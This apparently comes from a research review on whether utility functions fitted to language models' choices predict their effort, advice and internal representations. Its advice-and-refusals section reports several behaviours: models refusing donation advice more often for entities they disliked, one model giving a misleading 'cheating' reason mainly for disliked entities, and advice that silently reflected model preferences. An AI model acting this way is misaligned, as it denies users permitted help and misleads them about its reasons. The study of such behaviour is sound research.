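Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities predict effort. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were saving a number of people of some religion, people of some nationality, or animals of some species. In the fourth, they were political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each domain, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. On average, the functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the worst of the 28 predicted 88.9%.

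The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had offered, judged which text was better in each of the 8,400 pairs.

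An ideal agent might write better for an outcome it prefers. Suppose that careful work raises its chance of winning from 10% to 20% but uses up 0.2 units of utility. If the outcome is worth 5 units, the expected gain from care is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is more than 0.2, so the agent should take care. If the outcome is worth 1 unit, the expected gain is only 0.1, so it should not.

Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the first condition in each row, excluding ties.

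| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Direct call for effort or no such call | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

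Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a very small effect is possible, but not one close to the effect of telling the model that it must do well. Of the 28 combinations of model and task, 25 showed a reliable benefit from this call for effort and none showed one from the preferred outcome. The call for effort also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, compared with less than 2 words for a preferred outcome.

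Texts written for a preferred outcome did no better than texts written under the ordinary prompt. The models could have done better, since the texts they wrote when called on to make an effort easily beat those written under the ordinary prompt. The win rate did not rise with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, and texts written to save 1,000 people were no better than texts written for a contest with no stated outcome. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays did not change the result.

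Another possible explanation is that the models did not believe a sponsor would fund anything. An ideal agent would not work harder for a prize it thought was fictional, although it might still say which prize it would prefer if asked. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against this explanation, because they changed the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and did not use the fitted utilities to choose them. The models may have written worse because they did not want the harmful cause to win, or because the wording triggered a trained reluctance to help. In either case, the stated outcome affected their work, but their fitted rankings did not predict the effect.

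### What the null result rules out

Zhou and Ackerman found that, on these tasks, a model that reliably picks one outcome over another does not necessarily work harder to bring that outcome about. The fitted utility functions predicted choices very well but failed to predict effort, so a poor fit does not explain the failure.

An economist could try to defend the ideal-agent model by giving the AI models a different utility function, one that puts a lot of weight on following instructions and almost none on the sponsor's outcome. This function may well describe them better. But McGregor and colleagues showed that any behaviour fits some goal, so the new function needs to predict something that the economist did not use to construct it.

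The experiment does not show whether other incentives would work. Højmark and colleagues found that a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards strongly affected its actions late in training, so a model might respond to a high score even if it does not respond to a promise to save lives. Agents trained on long tasks may also differ from models that write a single short text, because their training rewards them for pursuing a result over many steps. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the strongest models because of the cost.

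They suggest that apparently misaligned preferences found in choice experiments are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable for preferences that could affect behaviour only through effort, but less reassuring for a model whose job is to make choices or advise on them.

### Advice, refusals and performance

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that preferences affect advice. They measured the preferences of five leading models over 72 entities that could receive donations, using pairwise choices and direct rankings. The two methods gave very similar orders, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then observed, in separate conversations, how the models behaved when a task involved these entities.

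| Behaviour | Relation to the models' preferences |
|---|---|
| Saying which of two entities a user should donate to | Very strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Dividing a hypothetical $100,000 donation | Strong in all five (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one slightly less, two no clear difference |
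| Research and computer security tasks done for an entity | No significant difference in any model |

The first result is the least surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The researchers also acknowledged in their prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Still, nobody had told the models to do so, and users who ask for advice would not know that it reflects the model's preferences.

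The models' preferences had little effect on how well they performed tasks. In the model with the clearest difference, accuracy on the reading questions was 88.9% for the least preferred entities and 89.5% for the most preferred. The longer tasks provide weaker evidence of no effect, because the researchers tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small difference. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh preferences when a task is framed as helping a user.

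Together with Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, this suggests a domain assumption in Musgrave's sense. A utility function fitted to a model's choices may predict its other choices among the same things, even when those choices take the form of advice, but it should not be used to predict how well the model does a job.

### Carrying preferences from one game to another

Even when preferences are inferred from choices, it matters which choices are used. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared two sources: 15 tests that behavioral economists use to measure concerns such as fairness, and the models' play in three games about shared resources. In these games, players could gain by contributing less or taking more than was good for the group. They used 24 sets of instructions to give the models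 different priorities over their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment.

Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games. The tests mostly examine one motive at a time, while the games involve trade-offs between motives. A model might favour the environment when nothing else is at stake but still put its own payoff first when the two conflict.

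Inferring preferences from a game is difficult too, because a player's moves also depend on how well it plans and what it expects others to do. Suppose a player can catch 10 fish now and leave none, or catch 6 now and 8 next season. If $\delta$ is the weight it puts on the next season, the second option is worth

$$6 + 8\delta$$

With $\delta = 1$ this comes to 14, and the player leaves some fish. With $\delta = 0.3$ it comes to 8.4, and the player takes all 10 now. An observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that the second player did not care about the environment, when it was only short-sighted. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with the weight on later rounds, the chance of looking only one step ahead, the tendency to repeat earlier moves, and random lapses.

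Models fitted this way to one game kept some of their predictive value in the other two. This is more encouraging for economists who hope to use a utility function fitted in one setting to predict behaviour in another. But the function had to be supplemented with a description of how the agent falls short of the ideal, and all three games involved the same four kinds of outcome.

### A cautious bid and what produced it

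AI researchers studying how a system makes its choices can run experiments that economists studying firms cannot. They can give a language model the same prompt hundreds of times, change one detail, and compare the answers. An economist cannot return a firm to last January, with the same staff and the same memories, and change one price to see what it does.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, did this with the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle that Bernoulli tried to solve with logarithmic utility. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss $n$, the player wins $2^n$ dollars. The average payoff is

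$$\frac{1}{2} \times 2 + \frac{1}{4} \times 4 + \frac{1}{8} \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

which has no limit, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. Most of the 28 language models in the study also made small bids. At the more random of two settings, 26 of them named a finite sum, and the median bid was $10.

An economist who saw only these bids might conclude that the models were as cautious as people, and fit a utility function to match. But Huang and colleagues also offered a version of the game that stopped after 20 tosses. Its average payoff is $21, because each toss contributes a dollar and the payment for 20 tails in a row adds one more. Of the 28 models, 26 bid that amount.

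The shorter game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so an agent that prefers more money to less should not bid more for it. Yet at least half of the models bid no more than $10 for the original, and all but two bid $21 for the shorter version, so at least 12 did both. No utility function that rises with money, however risk-averse, fits both bids. This may be because the models reproduced familiar answers to a famous puzzle when the average payoff was infinite, but calculated their bids when it was finite.

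Other changes to the prompt had weaker or less consistent effects. Varying the player's wealth from $100 to $10,000 often made little difference to the bids. Asking the models to answer like a human lowered many bids but left most of these patterns in place.

Huang and colleagues describe their study as a test of mechanisms, but they inferred the mechanisms from changes in the models' answers and did not examine internal activity. Such evidence can rule out a proposed process that predicts the wrong answers. As with the priority heuristic, however, it cannot show which of the processes that fit the answers produced them.

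### Changing a choice from the inside

Researchers can also look at the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. Mazeika and colleagues had used such numbers to estimate utilities, but this didn't show whether the models use the same information when they choose. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by changing the numbers.

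They began by asking two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to pick which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task. They then looked for a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that matched these utilities:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of the model's internal numbers after it reads a task, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated utility. On new tasks, the correlation between estimated and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

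The correlation could be high just because the weights detect a task's subject. If a model prefers mathematics tasks, for example, a detector for mathematics will predict its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. The estimates were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when Gemma played its usual role of a helpful assistant, and this order reversed when a prompt told it to play an evil character. A comparison method that used only the text of the conversation did not show the reversal.

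The strongest evidence came from an intervention in which the researchers added a multiple of $w$ to Gemma's internal numbers for one task and subtracted it for the other while Gemma was reading the pair. By varying the sign and size of the multiple, they could move the chance that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

This result is better evidence of a mechanism than anything in the choice experiments, because it shows that Gemma's choices can depend on an internal quantity that resembles a utility. That gives some reason to expect the fitted function to predict choices among new tasks. The experiment involved no probabilities or lotteries, so it does not show that Gemma calculates expected utilities. Gilg and colleagues measured which task the model chose, so their main result does not explain why preferred outcomes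 failed to make Zhou and Ackerman's models write better.

### Limits of looking inside

Qwen's internal numbers predicted its choices even better than Gemma's did, but changing them did not produce an effect similar to the one in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's different architecture may be responsible. A researcher who had looked only at the correlations would have expected Qwen to be at least as easy to control.

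The size of the effect also depends on the method. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, found that the intervention shifted Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs where the model had no firm favourite. For the later experiment, the researchers first searched for the stage of processing where the intervention worked best. This probably explains part of the difference, and it means a weak effect in one experiment is poor evidence that a model lacks such a quantity. The researchers also found several unrelated sets of weights that tracked Gemma's preferences, so the quantity is not unique.

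Other work on how models represent value is at an earlier stage. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small group of "value neurons" whose activity correlates with reward, and reports that disabling them might impair reasoning. It describes this evidence as preliminary, partly because the selected neurons overlap with unusually active parts of the network. Disabling such parts could impair reasoning even if they are unrelated to reward.

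Slama and colleagues give a reason for caution about the easier method of asking a model why it made a choice, or reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Friedman distrusted such evidence from businessmen. When models refused to answer reading questions that would earn money for an entity, some explained that answering would be cheating. But one model gave this reason more often for entities it liked less, although the rules of the competition were the same for all of them. Stated reasons were sometimes more informative. Another model said that it did not support an entity, and it said this almost only about its least preferred ones. The researchers had kept written reasoning to a minimum, so these results concern brief explanations. They could detect the misleading ones because they had repeated the same questions with 72 different names, a comparison that a user who receives a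 single refusal cannot make.
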